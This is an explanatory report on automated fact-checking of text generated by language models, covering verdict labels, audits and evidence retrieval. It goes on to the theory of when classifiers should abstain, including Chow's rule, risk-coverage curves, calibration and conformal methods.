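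A database designer can leave the status field blank for an unsettled claim or have it marked "unverified". If the field is blank, nobody can tell whether the check found nothing or never took place. An "unverified" entry, with the date and the sources searched, shows that someone checked the claim and could not settle it.

In later work, Friedman ties suspended judgement closely to inquiry, so that a person who suspends judgement about a question is still trying to answer it. This fits a researcher waiting for a newspaper from another library, but it fits less well when there is nowhere left to look. An archivist who has established that every record of the 1987 prize burned can stop investigating and still remain neutral about whether Berg won.

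## Checking written claims against sources

An archivist can check one claim about Anna Berg by hand. An encyclopedia article about her might contain fifty claims, and language models can now write millions of such articles. Researchers therefore use automated pipelines that split a text into single claims, retrieve sources, compare the claims with the sources and return a status for each one.

### One claim, step by step

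Saeed and Razniewski built such a pipeline for LLMpedia, their collection of encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory. One sample article is about Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the United States' wartime research office. It gives his birthplace as Everett, Massachusetts, and adds that he studied at Tufts University. The pipeline handles that sentence as follows:

1. Split. A language model breaks the text into claims that each state one fact and make sense alone. Here it should produce "Vannevar Bush was born in Everett, Massachusetts" and "Vannevar Bush studied at Tufts University". It skips opinions and vague statements, and it extracts at most ten claims per article.
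2. Retrieve. A program fetches Wikipedia's article on Vannevar Bush. It searches only for the subject's name, so the wording of the generated article can't influence which evidence turns up.
3. Compare. The language model, now acting as judge, reads each claim beside the evidence. Wikipedia also gives Everett as the birthplace.
4. Return a status. The claim about Everett is "supported". If Wikipedia named another town, it would be "refuted", since nobody has two birthplaces. If Wikipedia gave no birthplace, it would be "insufficient", which is this pipeline's word for unverified.

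The result can depend on how finely the first step splits a text. Suppose an article states that Berg won the 1987 prize for her second book, and the source confirms the prize but doesn't mention a book. The sentence is unverified if it is checked as a single claim, but if it is split in two, the claim that she won the prize is supported and only the claim about the book is unverified.

### Two labels or three

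The three labels come from FEVER, a dataset that James Thorne and colleagues published in 2018. It pairs claims derived from Wikipedia with relevant sentences and labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* credits the FEVER competition with the standard design, in which one program finds evidence and another predicts the label.

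Only some later tools for checking long texts from language models kept three labels. As Saeed and Razniewski recount, FActScore (2023) checked claims against Wikipedia and used two labels, "supported" and "not supported". VeriScore (2024) used three, but VeriFastScore (2025), a faster successor, went back to two.

Two labels, supported and unsupported, are enough for someone who only wants to know how much of a text its sources support. An editor needs a third label to separate refuted sentences from unverified ones, because a refuted sentence has to be corrected or deleted, while an unverified one may only need a better source.

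### Over a million articles from memory

LLMpedia shows how much the choice of labels can matter. Three language models wrote roughly 1.3 million articles without looking anything up. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote just over a million of them. It started with an article on Vannevar Bush, then wrote about the subjects that article linked to, and so on.

The evidence came from Wikipedia and, in a separate check, from a list of 133 other websites, such as encyclopedias, government sites, academic publishers and news agencies. The judge was gpt-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model. Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 of the gpt-5-mini articles at random and found that Wikipedia covered 567 of their subjects. In those 567 articles, 68.4% of claims were supported, 30.5% were unverifiable and 1.2% were refuted. (The figures add up to 100.1% because of rounding.)

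The same results can make the text look bad or almost faultless:

| Method of scoring | Calculation | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels, with "not supported" read as wrong | 30.5 + 1.2 | About 32% |
| Three labels | 1.2 refuted, 30.5 unresolved | Between 1.2% and 31.7% |
| Precision, which leaves out unverifiable claims | 1.2 / (68.4 + 1.2) | About 1.7% |

Precision here is the number of supported claims divided by the number supported or refuted, which gives 98.3%. Saeed and Razniewski report 97.1% because they calculate precision for each article and then take the average. An article with one supported claim, one refuted claim and eight unverifiable ones has a precision of 50%, and it counts as much in that average as an article whose ten claims were each supported or refuted.

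Treating precision as the accuracy of the whole text means assuming that the unverifiable claims are true about as often as the others. That seems optimistic, because the claims that Wikipedia doesn't settle are likely to concern obscure details, which a language model has probably read less about.

Saeed and Razniewski take the more favourable view that the gap is a problem of coverage, not of hallucination. They point out that the share of supported claims fell from 94.0% in articles one link away from Bush to 56.0% in articles six links away. The unverifiable share rose from 4.0% to 43.0%, while the refuted share never rose above 2%.

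But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a false claim counts as refuted only if a source contradicts it, and such sources become rarer along with sources that could support a true claim. The refuted share could therefore stay flat even if the number of false claims grew. Among the claims the judge settled, errors rose from 2.1% one link away to 3.5% six links away. This increase is small, but it is consistent with false claims becoming more common with distance.

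The unverifiable share also depends heavily on the sources. In another test, gpt-5-mini wrote articles on 1,000 of the most-edited subjects in Wikipedia. When the same judge checked the same articles against each source, 13.3% of the claims were unverifiable using Wikipedia and 23.0% using the other websites.

The headline figures leave out the 433 articles whose subjects Wikipedia doesn't cover. If the claims in those articles also counted as unverified, the supported share of the random sample would fall from 68.4% to about 39%. The other websites had usable evidence on 311 of the 433 subjects, and 57.6% of the claims about those 311 were supported. The remaining 122 subjects had no usable source.

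Saeed and Razniewski also contrast the 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The comparison is loose because an exam answer is either right or wrong, but an unverifiable claim may well be right.

### What the human audit found

To test the judge, Saeed and Razniewski gave a human annotator 99 of its verdicts from the Wikipedia check, 33 of each kind. The annotator saw the same evidence as the judge, said whether each verdict was right, and chose another if it was not.

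| Judge's verdict | Verdicts in the sample | Annotator agreed | Annotator's own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 33 | 87.9% | 37 |
| Refuted | 33 | 81.8% | 24 |
| Insufficient | 33 | 93.9% | 38 |

The annotator found 24 refuted claims where the judge had found 33. In a smaller sample of 30 verdicts based on the other websites, the annotator found 7 and the judge 10. Saeed and Razniewski expected "refuted" to be the hardest label, since people and judges often disagree about whether a source contradicts a claim or doesn't mention it.

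However, the columns of the table can't all be correct. If the annotator agreed with 81.8% of the judge's 33 "refuted" verdicts, they agreed with 27, so the annotator's total of refuted claims can't be as low as 24. Either way, the judge seems to have called too many claims refuted.

Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, because the annotator's total for "supported" was only four higher than the judge's. That holds for a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, but the articles contain far more supported claims than refuted ones. If the annotator's 12% disagreement on "supported" verdicts applied to all of them, about 8 percentage points would leave that category. Corrections to the other verdicts could add back at most 2 points, so the supported share would fall from 68.4% to about 62% at best. This is a rough estimate from four disputed verdicts, and the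 true figure could easily be higher or lower, but it suggests that the 68.4% is less secure than the similar totals imply.

The refuted share is even more sensitive. Each of the 33 "insufficient" verdicts in the sample stands for about 0.9% of all claims. If one of them should have been "refuted", the refuted share would rise from 1.2% to about 2.1%.

The audit also can't show whether the pipeline missed a source, because the annotator read only what the judge had read.

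### When the search finds nothing

LLMpedia's judge must return "insufficient" for any claim about something the evidence doesn't mention. It can return "refuted" only if the evidence contains an explicit statement that conflicts with the claim. In one example from the judge's instructions, the claim is that a school opened in 1920. A source that dates the school to 1850 refutes the claim, but a source that only places it in Paris does not. A program then looks for "refuted" verdicts whose explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention" and changes them to "insufficient". It changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

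Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, chose a different rule. Their system, ProClaim, checks scientific claims against the research literature, for example that one protein activates another or that a certain object is a planet. It returns "refute" if the literature contradicts the claim, but also if a thorough search finds nothing that substantiates it. It returns "uncertain" if the relevant evidence is ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting.

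Ai and colleagues reason that a scientific claim carries the burden of proof. They state that "refute" means the evidence doesn't justify accepting the claim, not that the claim is false. A ProClaim "refute" can therefore mean what this report calls unverified, so it is a mistake to count all its refuted claims as falsehoods.

The rule suits curators of scientific databases, who have to decide whether an entry stays. ProClaim's test set has 718 claims from five such databases, and 121 of its "refute" labels are entries that the curators of one database rejected. Few scientists publish a finding that two proteins do not interact, so a rule that required an explicit contradiction would leave many bad entries in place.

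The two rules rest on opposite assumptions about how complete the source is. LLMpedia's rule allows for a source that leaves out any number of true facts. This is sensible when checking claims about a minor poet against Wikipedia, but it wastes information when the source is complete. For example, if a full list of prizewinners doesn't include Berg, it shows that Berg didn't win.

LLMpedia's rule also has trouble with details that a language model has invented, which are a common kind of hallucination. If an article credits Berg with an invented medal, no source is likely to state that the medal doesn't exist, so the claim will stay "insufficient" however long anyone searches. This is another reason not to read 1.2% as the share of false claims.

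ProClaim's rule works only when the detection probability is high, meaning that the literature is likely to contain support for a true claim and the search is likely to find it. The rule fails for true claims that nobody has studied yet and whenever the search is shallow. Ai and colleagues tested this on 406 claims about proteins. When a language model read one abstract chosen by experts, its verdict matched the database 60.3% of the time. When it read the top five abstracts from a single search, the match fell to 52.2%. In both cases it returned "refute" too often because it treated missing support as a reason to reject the claim.

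ProClaim therefore searches in rounds. It notes facts from each paper and whether they favour the claim, then uses these notes to choose the next search. A separate program scores how sufficient the evidence is, and the search stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds. The score depends partly on how relevant the papers are and whether they agree. It does not estimate the detection probability, but Ai and colleagues could do so by counting how many of the 403 claims labelled "support" ProClaim finds support for.

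On the full test set, ProClaim agreed with the databases on 73% of claims. Two general-purpose coding agents with the same search tools, Claude Code and Codex, each agreed on 68%. All the systems used the same label definitions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rule helps.

*ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a fact-checker built on small language models. Under its instructions, the model should label a claim "refuted" if it lacks credible supporting sources, and "not enough evidence" only if a thorough search finds nothing relevant. A search that finds nothing fits both descriptions, so the instructions don't determine which label the model should choose.

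*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests how language models reason about missing facts, using a stricter rule. A model may answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question, and must otherwise answer "unknown". A list that is complete for another year or another prize doesn't count. In effect, this applies the closed-world assumption only where the records are complete.

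A claim can also count as an error if the writer was supposed to use a single document and that document doesn't support it. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes a system at the job site Indeed that checks text from language models against sources such as résumés. If the text lists five years of Python programming experience for a candidate and the résumé doesn't support this, the system can label the claim "fabricated". The candidate may have the experience, but the model had no basis for including it.

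| Source of the rule | Result when nothing supports or contradicts the claim | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Saeed and Razniewski | Insufficient | The source may omit true facts |
| Ai and colleagues | Refute, after a thorough search | The literature supports true claims, and the search would find that support |
| *ClaimCheck* | Refuted or not enough evidence | Unclear, since the instructions overlap |
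| *When Absence Is Evidence* | "No" if the evidence is complete for the question, otherwise unknown | Somebody knows what the evidence covers |
| Qi and colleagues | Fabricated | The writer should have used only the document |

A percentage of "refuted" claims therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it.

### How the evidence goes wrong

Even with a good rule, a pipeline can only check claims against the evidence it has. LLMpedia's pipeline reads only the subject's Wikipedia page. If Wikipedia listed Berg's prize only in an article about the prize, the pipeline would label the claim "insufficient". Some of the 30.5% may therefore be claims that another Wikipedia page would confirm or refute.

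Searching a large collection lowers accuracy more. Pavlíček and colleagues, whose fact-checker misclassified the Labor Day claim, ran it twice on 293 claims, once with small collections that contained little besides the right evidence and once with the full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages. With the same model and instructions, accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower on the full collections, depending on the dataset. More elaborate search methods, including an agent that chose its own searches, did not recover the lost accuracy.

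*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when evidence chosen by human annotators replaced the evidence systems had found. Search results also varied a lot by subject. For a set of expert-written claims about biomedicine, the best search method put 73% of the relevant documents among its first five results. For social-media posts about the climate, the best method managed 12%, and language models were less accurate with the retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

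Some claims can be verified only by combining several passages. Pavlíček and colleagues use the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. One passage names the founder as Mira, another gives her birthplace as Alder, and a third places Alder in France. Together they establish the claim, but a judge that reads them separately will find each one insufficient. The third passage is also hard to find, because the only content word it shares with the claim is "France".

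Evidence about the wrong person or thing is more dangerous than missing evidence, because it can lead to a definite but wrong verdict. If there are two poets called Anna Berg, a checker may reject a correct date of birth because it found a page about the other one. The experts who checked some of ProClaim's claims had to watch for proteins with similar names, such as CDK2 and CK2. Confusing such names is a major source of errors in databases that software compiles from papers. Saeed and Razniewski also found an article in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's language model writes, that blended three people called Martin Schmidt. A checker that used this article as evidence could reach a confident verdict about a person who doesn't exist.

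Pages also go out of date. Saeed and Razniewski ran their checks between January and March 2026 and note that later sources may settle claims that were unverifiable then. An old page can also contradict a claim that has since become true, such as a claim that names a new mayor. The answers researchers use to grade a checker can go out of date too. When Qi and colleagues made their checks stricter, the checks began to disagree with some human labels, and a review found that 67 of those labels were out of date. A verdict should therefore include the date of its sources as well as the date of the check.

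The third label can cover two different situations. Under LLMpedia's rules, a page that never mentions Berg's prize and a page that only puts her on the shortlist both lead to "insufficient". *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) warns against treating these as the same. The difference affects how researchers should test a checker. If all the "not enough information" examples in a test come with irrelevant passages, a model can score well by noticing that they are off topic. It may still fail on the shortlist page, which is on topic but doesn't settle the claim.

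Like the AVeriTeC dataset, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives conflicting evidence a separate label. It also requires the checker to cite the evidence on both sides.

Combining results from systems with different labels is risky for the same reason. ProClaim labels a claim "uncertain" when relevant evidence exists but doesn't settle it, and "refute" when a thorough search finds no relevant evidence. LLMpedia labels a claim "insufficient" when it finds no relevant evidence. A program that treated "uncertain" and "insufficient" as synonyms would give claims without relevant evidence different verdicts depending on which system checked them.

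### Can models tell "refuted" from "insufficient"?

Recent measurements suggest that many models are poor at telling these labels apart, and that they err in different directions. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compared three open models on scientific claims. The correct label for 50.4% of the claims was "not enough evidence".

| | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
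|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims labelled "not enough evidence" | 63.9% | 60.0% | 48.2% |
| Contradicted claims labelled "support" | 2 | 32 | 57 |
| "Not enough evidence" claims labelled "support" | 35 | 65 | 179 |

Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 were too cautious, often returning "not enough evidence" for claims that had a definite answer. Mistral frequently used the label for the wrong claims, but its total was about right because it missed roughly as many claims that should have had the label. Judging the three models by how often they used the label would therefore favor Mistral, even though it declared contradicted claims supported more often than the other two did.

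The same study tested a safeguard in which a smaller program, trained to judge whether one text follows from or contradicts another, gave its own verdict on each claim. If it disagreed with the language model, the combined system returned "not enough evidence". For Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overrode 133 correct ones. For Llama 3.1 it corrected 29 and overrode 145, and for Mistral it corrected 77 and overrode 178. The smaller program was right in only 12% to 14% of the disagreements, so most of them reflected its weakness and were little guide to the evidence. A disagreement between two checkers is a good reason to return "unverified" only if both are reliable.

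Systems entered in competitions have the same weakness. Pavlíček and colleagues report that in the second shared task on AVeriTeC, no system scored above 0.1 on the claims labelled as having not enough evidence or conflicting evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports a score of 0.536 for the winning system on AVeriTeC as a whole. That competition, held in 2025, required open models that fit on a modest graphics processor and took at most a minute per claim, so larger systems may do better.

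A model's size may affect the type of mistakes it makes as well as the number. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joren and colleagues, who gave models either enough or too little information to answer a question. Small models sometimes abstained or made mistakes even when they had enough information, while large models tended to answer when they had too little. A newer model that returns fewer "insufficient" verdicts is therefore not necessarily better at reading evidence.

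Every claim in ProClaim's test set is labelled "support" or "refute", so an answer of "uncertain" always counts as a miss. On its 85 claims about nuclear physics, Claude Code answered "uncertain" 65% of the time and matched the correct label for 22% of the claims, while choosing among the three verdicts at random matched 34%. Claude Code may have answered "uncertain" too readily, or the papers it found may really have been inconclusive. The labels can't show which, so somebody would have to read what it retrieved and decide, for each claim, whether that evidence was enough to support or refute it.

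## Calibration and selective prediction: when abstaining pays

Whether Claude Code was right to answer "uncertain" about so many nuclear-physics claims depends partly on how harmful a wrong verdict would have been. A system can still guess when a check is inconclusive. A guess that is right 60% of the time may be good enough for a pub quiz but not for an obituary. In two papers, from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should guess or abstain, starting with machines that read printed characters.

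### Chow's rule

Suppose a system scores 1 point for a right answer, loses L points for a wrong one and scores 0 for abstaining. If its best answer has probability p of being right, answering scores on average:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

The average score for answering is above zero only if p exceeds L/(1 + L), the confidence threshold. If L is 3, the threshold is 0.75. Answering at p = 0.6 then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the system should abstain.

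| Points lost for a wrong answer (L) | Confidence threshold | Average score for answering at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 16 | 0.94 | −5.8 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −39 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always improves the expected score. This applies to tests that score language models by accuracy. The row for 16 matches the scoring in SV-COMP, the software verification competition. The verifier that guessed "true" for its 40 undecided programs lost points because only 90% of those guesses were right, and it needed 94% to break even.

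Researchers write the same rule in several ways. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) starts from a confidence threshold and derives the points from it. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

Others assign a penalty of 1 to an error, c to abstaining and 0 to a right answer. For a yes-or-no claim, the system should then answer "true" if the claim's probability is above 1 − c, "false" if it is below c, and abstain in between. (L = 3 corresponds to c = 0.25.) If c is 0.5 or more, the system should never abstain, because one of the two answers always has at least an even chance. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need the exact probability. If c is 0.2, the system should answer "true" whether a claim's probability is 0.88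 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8.

Some errors are worse than others. The general rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) is to choose the answer with the lowest expected loss, and to abstain if abstaining has a lower loss. Suppose the loss is 9 for crediting Anna Berg with a prize she didn't win, 1 for denying her a prize she did win, and 0.5 for abstaining. The archive should then answer "she won" only if the probability that she won is above 0.94, but it can answer "she did not win" whenever that probability is below 0.5.

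The threshold for answering also depends on what happens when the system abstains. If it can pass the question to an archivist who is right 95% of the time and charges the equivalent of 0.2 points, then with L = 3 abstaining is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, and the system should answer only if p is above 0.9. If a reader on a deadline loses a point when she gets no answer, the threshold falls to 0.5.

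The derivation takes p as given. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) note in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that Chow assumed the designer knows the underlying probabilities exactly. In practice, the system has to estimate them. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found Chow's rule performed badly when the estimates were far off, and that they proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer.

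### Coverage and selective risk

A designer who doesn't trust the estimates can test the system on questions with known answers. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, the designer hopes, selective risk.

Suppose a system answers ten questions, and we rank its answers from most to least confident. The first four are right, the fifth is wrong, the sixth and seventh are right, and the last three are wrong. The table shows what happens if the system gives only its most confident answers and abstains on the rest.

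| Answers given | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Score if L = 1 | Score if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 3 | 33% | 3 | −3 |
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% | 2 | −6 |

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The curve in this example doesn't rise steadily. The fifth answer is wrong and the next two are right, so risk falls from 20% to 14% as coverage goes from 50% to 70%.

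The system does best by giving seven answers when L is 1 and four when L is 3. The best choice changes at L = 2, where the confidence threshold is 2/3, because two of the three extra answers (the fifth, sixth and seventh) are right.

Ten questions are far too few to set a real threshold. The selective risk of 0% at 40% coverage comes from four right answers in a row, which a system that is wrong half the time would get about once in sixteen attempts.

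### The area under the curve

Researchers who compare methods often want one number for the whole curve, because they don't know what threshold a future user will choose. They usually use the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. With ten answers, one can calculate it by averaging the ten selective risks, which gives 0.149 here. If all six right answers had come before the four wrong ones, the area would have been 0.113, and in a random order it would average 0.4.

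Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to confident errors. When ten answers are ranked from most to least confident, a wrong answer in first place counts towards all ten selective risks, including the one computed from that answer alone. It adds 0.293 to the area, compared with 0.01 for a wrong answer in last place.

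As a result, the area can favour a system that is worse in both accuracy and ranking. Take two systems with ten answers each, again in falling order of confidence:

- System A: wrong, then seven right, then two wrong.
- System B: three right, wrong, right, three wrong, two right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all ten answers | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one | 67% | 63% |
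| Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.256 |
| Area under the generalised curve (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The last row shows the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose. At each coverage, they divide the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions, including those on which the system abstained. The result, which they call the generalised risk, is the chance that a question gets a wrong answer. A confident error still counts for more than a hesitant one, but 10 times as much instead of 29 times. The area always improves if either accuracy or ranking improves while the other stays the same.

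When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of measuring confidence on six image datasets, switching to the new area changed the top three on five of them. On one dataset, the old area gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking. The other method scored worse because of a handful of very confident errors among its 446. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the old area may penalize a method for correct answers that the labels mark as wrong.

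However, System B's three most confident answers are all right, so it scores 3 if it gives only those. System A has to give a wrong answer before it reaches a right one, so its best score is 7 − L, or zero if it abstains throughout. A user for whom L is more than 4 should therefore choose System B. An average over every possible threshold doesn't show which system is better at a particular L, so anyone who knows L should compare the systems at that value.

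### Why calibration is not enough

About 80% of the answers that a calibrated system gives with 80% confidence should be right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. A designer can then apply Chow's rule directly to the stated confidence.

A system can be calibrated and still be useless for deciding when to abstain. Suppose one system gives every answer a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time. It is calibrated, but nobody can tell which answers to withhold. Another calibrated system is also right 60% of the time overall, but it gives half its answers a confidence of 90% and the other half 30%, so its scores show which answers to withhold.

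| | Always 60% | Half 90%, half 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated? | Yes | Yes |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.75 | 0% | 50% |
| Selective risk | Undefined, since it gives no answers | 10% |
| Points per 100 questions if L = 3 | 0 | 30 |

Calibration at least protects the user of the 60% system. With L = 3, the system abstains on everything and loses nothing, whereas answering everything would lose 60 points per 100 questions.

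A system can also rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it gives every right answer 99% confidence and every wrong one 98%, a threshold of 75% lets all the errors through, but a threshold of 98.5% stops them all. This miscalibration is easy to repair with some questions whose answers are known. Terven and colleagues used 500 such questions to fit a formula that converts a language model's raw confidence into a probability. A formula that keeps the answers in the same order can't change the risk-coverage curve. To improve the order, they trained a second model to judge the answers, which raised coverage on trivia questions from about 20% to 31% and lowered selective risk from 23% to 14.5%.

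### Learning without mistakes

As the penalty for errors grows, the threshold L/(1 + L) approaches 1. A designer who can't accept any errors needs a system that answers only when it can't be wrong. Several groups have shown that such a system is possible under strong assumptions.

Suppose the poetry prize had a maximum length for entries, from 1 to 100 pages, and nobody remembers what it was. The jury accepted every book within the limit and rejected every longer one. According to the records, it accepted a 40-page book and rejected a 60-page one, so the limit was between 40 and 59 pages. Every limit in that range allows a 35-page book and excludes a 70-page one, so the system can answer for both. A 50-page book would be accepted under some of those limits and rejected under others, so the system returns "I don't know".

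The version space is the set of rules that still fit the examples. A system that answers only when every rule in it gives the same answer is never wrong, provided that the true rule was on the original list and every record is correct. If the true limit were 35 pages, for example, and a clerk wrote "accepted" beside a 40-page book that the jury had rejected, the system would wrongly answer that a 38-page book was eligible.

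*Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) used version spaces for "reliable and useful" learning. The learned classifier must never misclassify anything, and with high probability it must return "I don't know" only rarely. This is hard for complicated rules, so Rivest and Sloan assume a teacher who breaks the rule into parts and supplies labelled examples of each. For the prize, the teacher might first teach "within the page limit", then "lives in the region", and then how the two combine. This increases coverage, but somebody has to know the rule well enough to break it into parts. *Learning reliably and with one-sided error* later derived limits on how many examples this kind of learning needs.

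El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that answering only when all the rules that fit the training data give the same answer achieves the highest coverage of any method that never errs. If the list of possible rules is finite, the upper bound on the share of cases where the system abstains shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. The bound also grows with the length of the list, so including more rules to be safe lowers the guaranteed coverage.

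With an infinite list, the guarantee can disappear. Linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, are an example. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe data for which any learner that must never err has to abstain on everything. They guarantee coverage for more favorable data, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. They also give a practical test for whether to abstain on a new case. The system adds the case to the training data with one label, then with the other. If a line can separate the classes both times, the training data doesn't determine the label, and the system must abstain.

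This method uses unanimity instead of a confidence score. As long as the assumptions hold, unanimity rules out error, which even a score of 99.9% can't do.

Real data usually contain errors, and the true rule may not be among those a system considers. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) allows for both problems but gives a weaker guarantee. By abstaining on some cases, a system can match the best rule it considers on the cases it answers, so it will still often be wrong if that rule is often wrong on those cases. The exact method is too slow to run in general, so the paper uses an approximation.

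### "Knows what it knows"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that receives cases one at a time and either answers or returns "I don't know", after which it sees the right answer. An adversary may choose both the true rule and the cases. Every answer the learner gives must be accurate, and there must be a limit on how often it returns "I don't know".

If the observations contain no errors and the list of possible rules is finite, the unanimity method meets both conditions. Whenever the remaining rules disagree, the right answer eliminates at least one of them. With 100 possible page limits, the system can therefore return "I don't know" at most 99 times.

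A hostile questioner can make the system use all 99 of its "I do not know" answers. He first asks about a book of 100 pages, which only a limit of 100 would allow. The system answers "I do not know" and then learns that the jury rejected the book. He then asks about 99 pages, then 98, and so on, and each rejection rules out only one limit.

For some problems, a system that may never make a mistake has to abstain a very large number of times. Suppose a lottery has 2^20 tickets, about a million, and only one wins. A system allowed one mistake can answer "this ticket loses" until it is wrong, but a system allowed none must answer "I don't know" for every new ticket until the winner turns up, which could take 1,048,575 questions.

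Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, therefore allow a few mistakes. The system gives the majority's answer when only a few of the remaining rules disagree, and abstains only when many do. If the majority's answer is wrong, only those few rules remain. With one mistake allowed, the system needs only about 14 abstentions, instead of 99, to find the right page limit among 100 possibilities. The calculation is the same as in the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with two eggs to break.

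When outcomes vary randomly, a learner also has to abstain more often to keep the promise. Li and colleagues consider a learner that has to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Their formula requires 738 tosses for the estimate to be within 5 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability, and the learner returns "I don't know" before each toss. The guarantee is also weaker, because there is now a 5% chance that the whole run fails.

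Returning "I don't know" can also help a system learn. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to find the lowest-cost route out of three. An agent that guesses the unknown costs settles on a route that costs 13 and never discovers the one that costs 12, while an agent that tracks which costs it can't yet work out tries the unfamiliar route and finds it.

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) connects this work to Chow's rule by treating "knows what it knows" learning as the case where the penalty is infinite for an error and finite for an abstention. Few real errors carry an infinite penalty, and the lottery shows how much a designer gives up by assuming they do.

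### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods promise less but need no list of possible rules. They choose the confidence threshold from past questions in a way that limits the chance of giving a wrong answer to the next one. Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, set out the general recipe, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024. For abstention it works like this:

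1. Choose the highest acceptable chance of a wrong answer, α, and collect n questions with known answers.
2. For each possible threshold, count the number e of questions that the system would answer wrongly.
3. Use the lowest threshold for which (e + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

The extra 1 allows for the system getting the new question wrong. With the ten answers from the earlier table and α = 0.2, the system may make one error, since 2/11 is about 0.18. It can therefore give its seven most confident answers. With α = 0.1 it may make no errors and can give only four. With α = 0.05 it has to abstain on everything, because even with no errors the fraction is 1/11, or about 0.09. Meeting that limit requires at least 19 test questions.

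The proof assumes that the old questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from the same source meet this condition. The system's confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, though poor scores will lower coverage.

Terven and colleagues point out that the result limits the chance that the system answers *and* is wrong, which differs from the error rate among its answers. If α is 0.05 and the system receives 1,000 questions, it should give at most about 50 wrong answers on average. That is an error rate of under 6% if it answers 900 questions, but up to 50% if it answers only 100, and the guarantee holds in both cases. It also holds for a system that always abstains.

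A reader who wants to know how far to trust an answer needs the selective risk. The conformal limit is more useful to an operator who has to pay for each mistake, however many questions the system answers.

### Comparison with a verifier's "unknown"

A sound verifier that returns "unknown" and a language model that abstains at low confidence may look the same to a user, but the answers they do give differ in reliability. The verifier's definite verdicts are all correct. If the language model has a selective risk of 5%, about 50 of its next 1,000 answers will be wrong, and the model can't identify which ones.

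| Method | What holds for the answers it gives | What it needs | What it pays in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound verifier | Each one is correct | An exact claim and sound checkers | "Unknown" whenever it finds no certificate |
| Unanimous version space | Each one is correct | The true rule on the list, and examples without errors | Sometimes everything |
| "Knows what it knows", without noise | Each one is correct | The same, plus the right answer after each "I don't know" | Up to one abstention fewer than the number of rules |
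| Conformal abstention | Wrong answers are rare as a share of all questions | Exchangeable questions | Depends on how well confidence ranks the answers |
| A threshold on calibrated confidence | The average error rate is low | Accurate probabilities | The same |

The difference grows when a conclusion depends on many answers. If a biography of Berg relies on twenty independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is 36%. An argument can combine twenty verdicts from a sound verifier without this loss of reliability.

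An error rate of 5% describes questions drawn from a particular source. Someone who wants to mislead the system can find the questions it gets wrong and ask only those, so the error rate among its answers could be 100%. Choosing difficult inputs can make a sound verifier return "unknown" more often, but can't make it return a false verdict.

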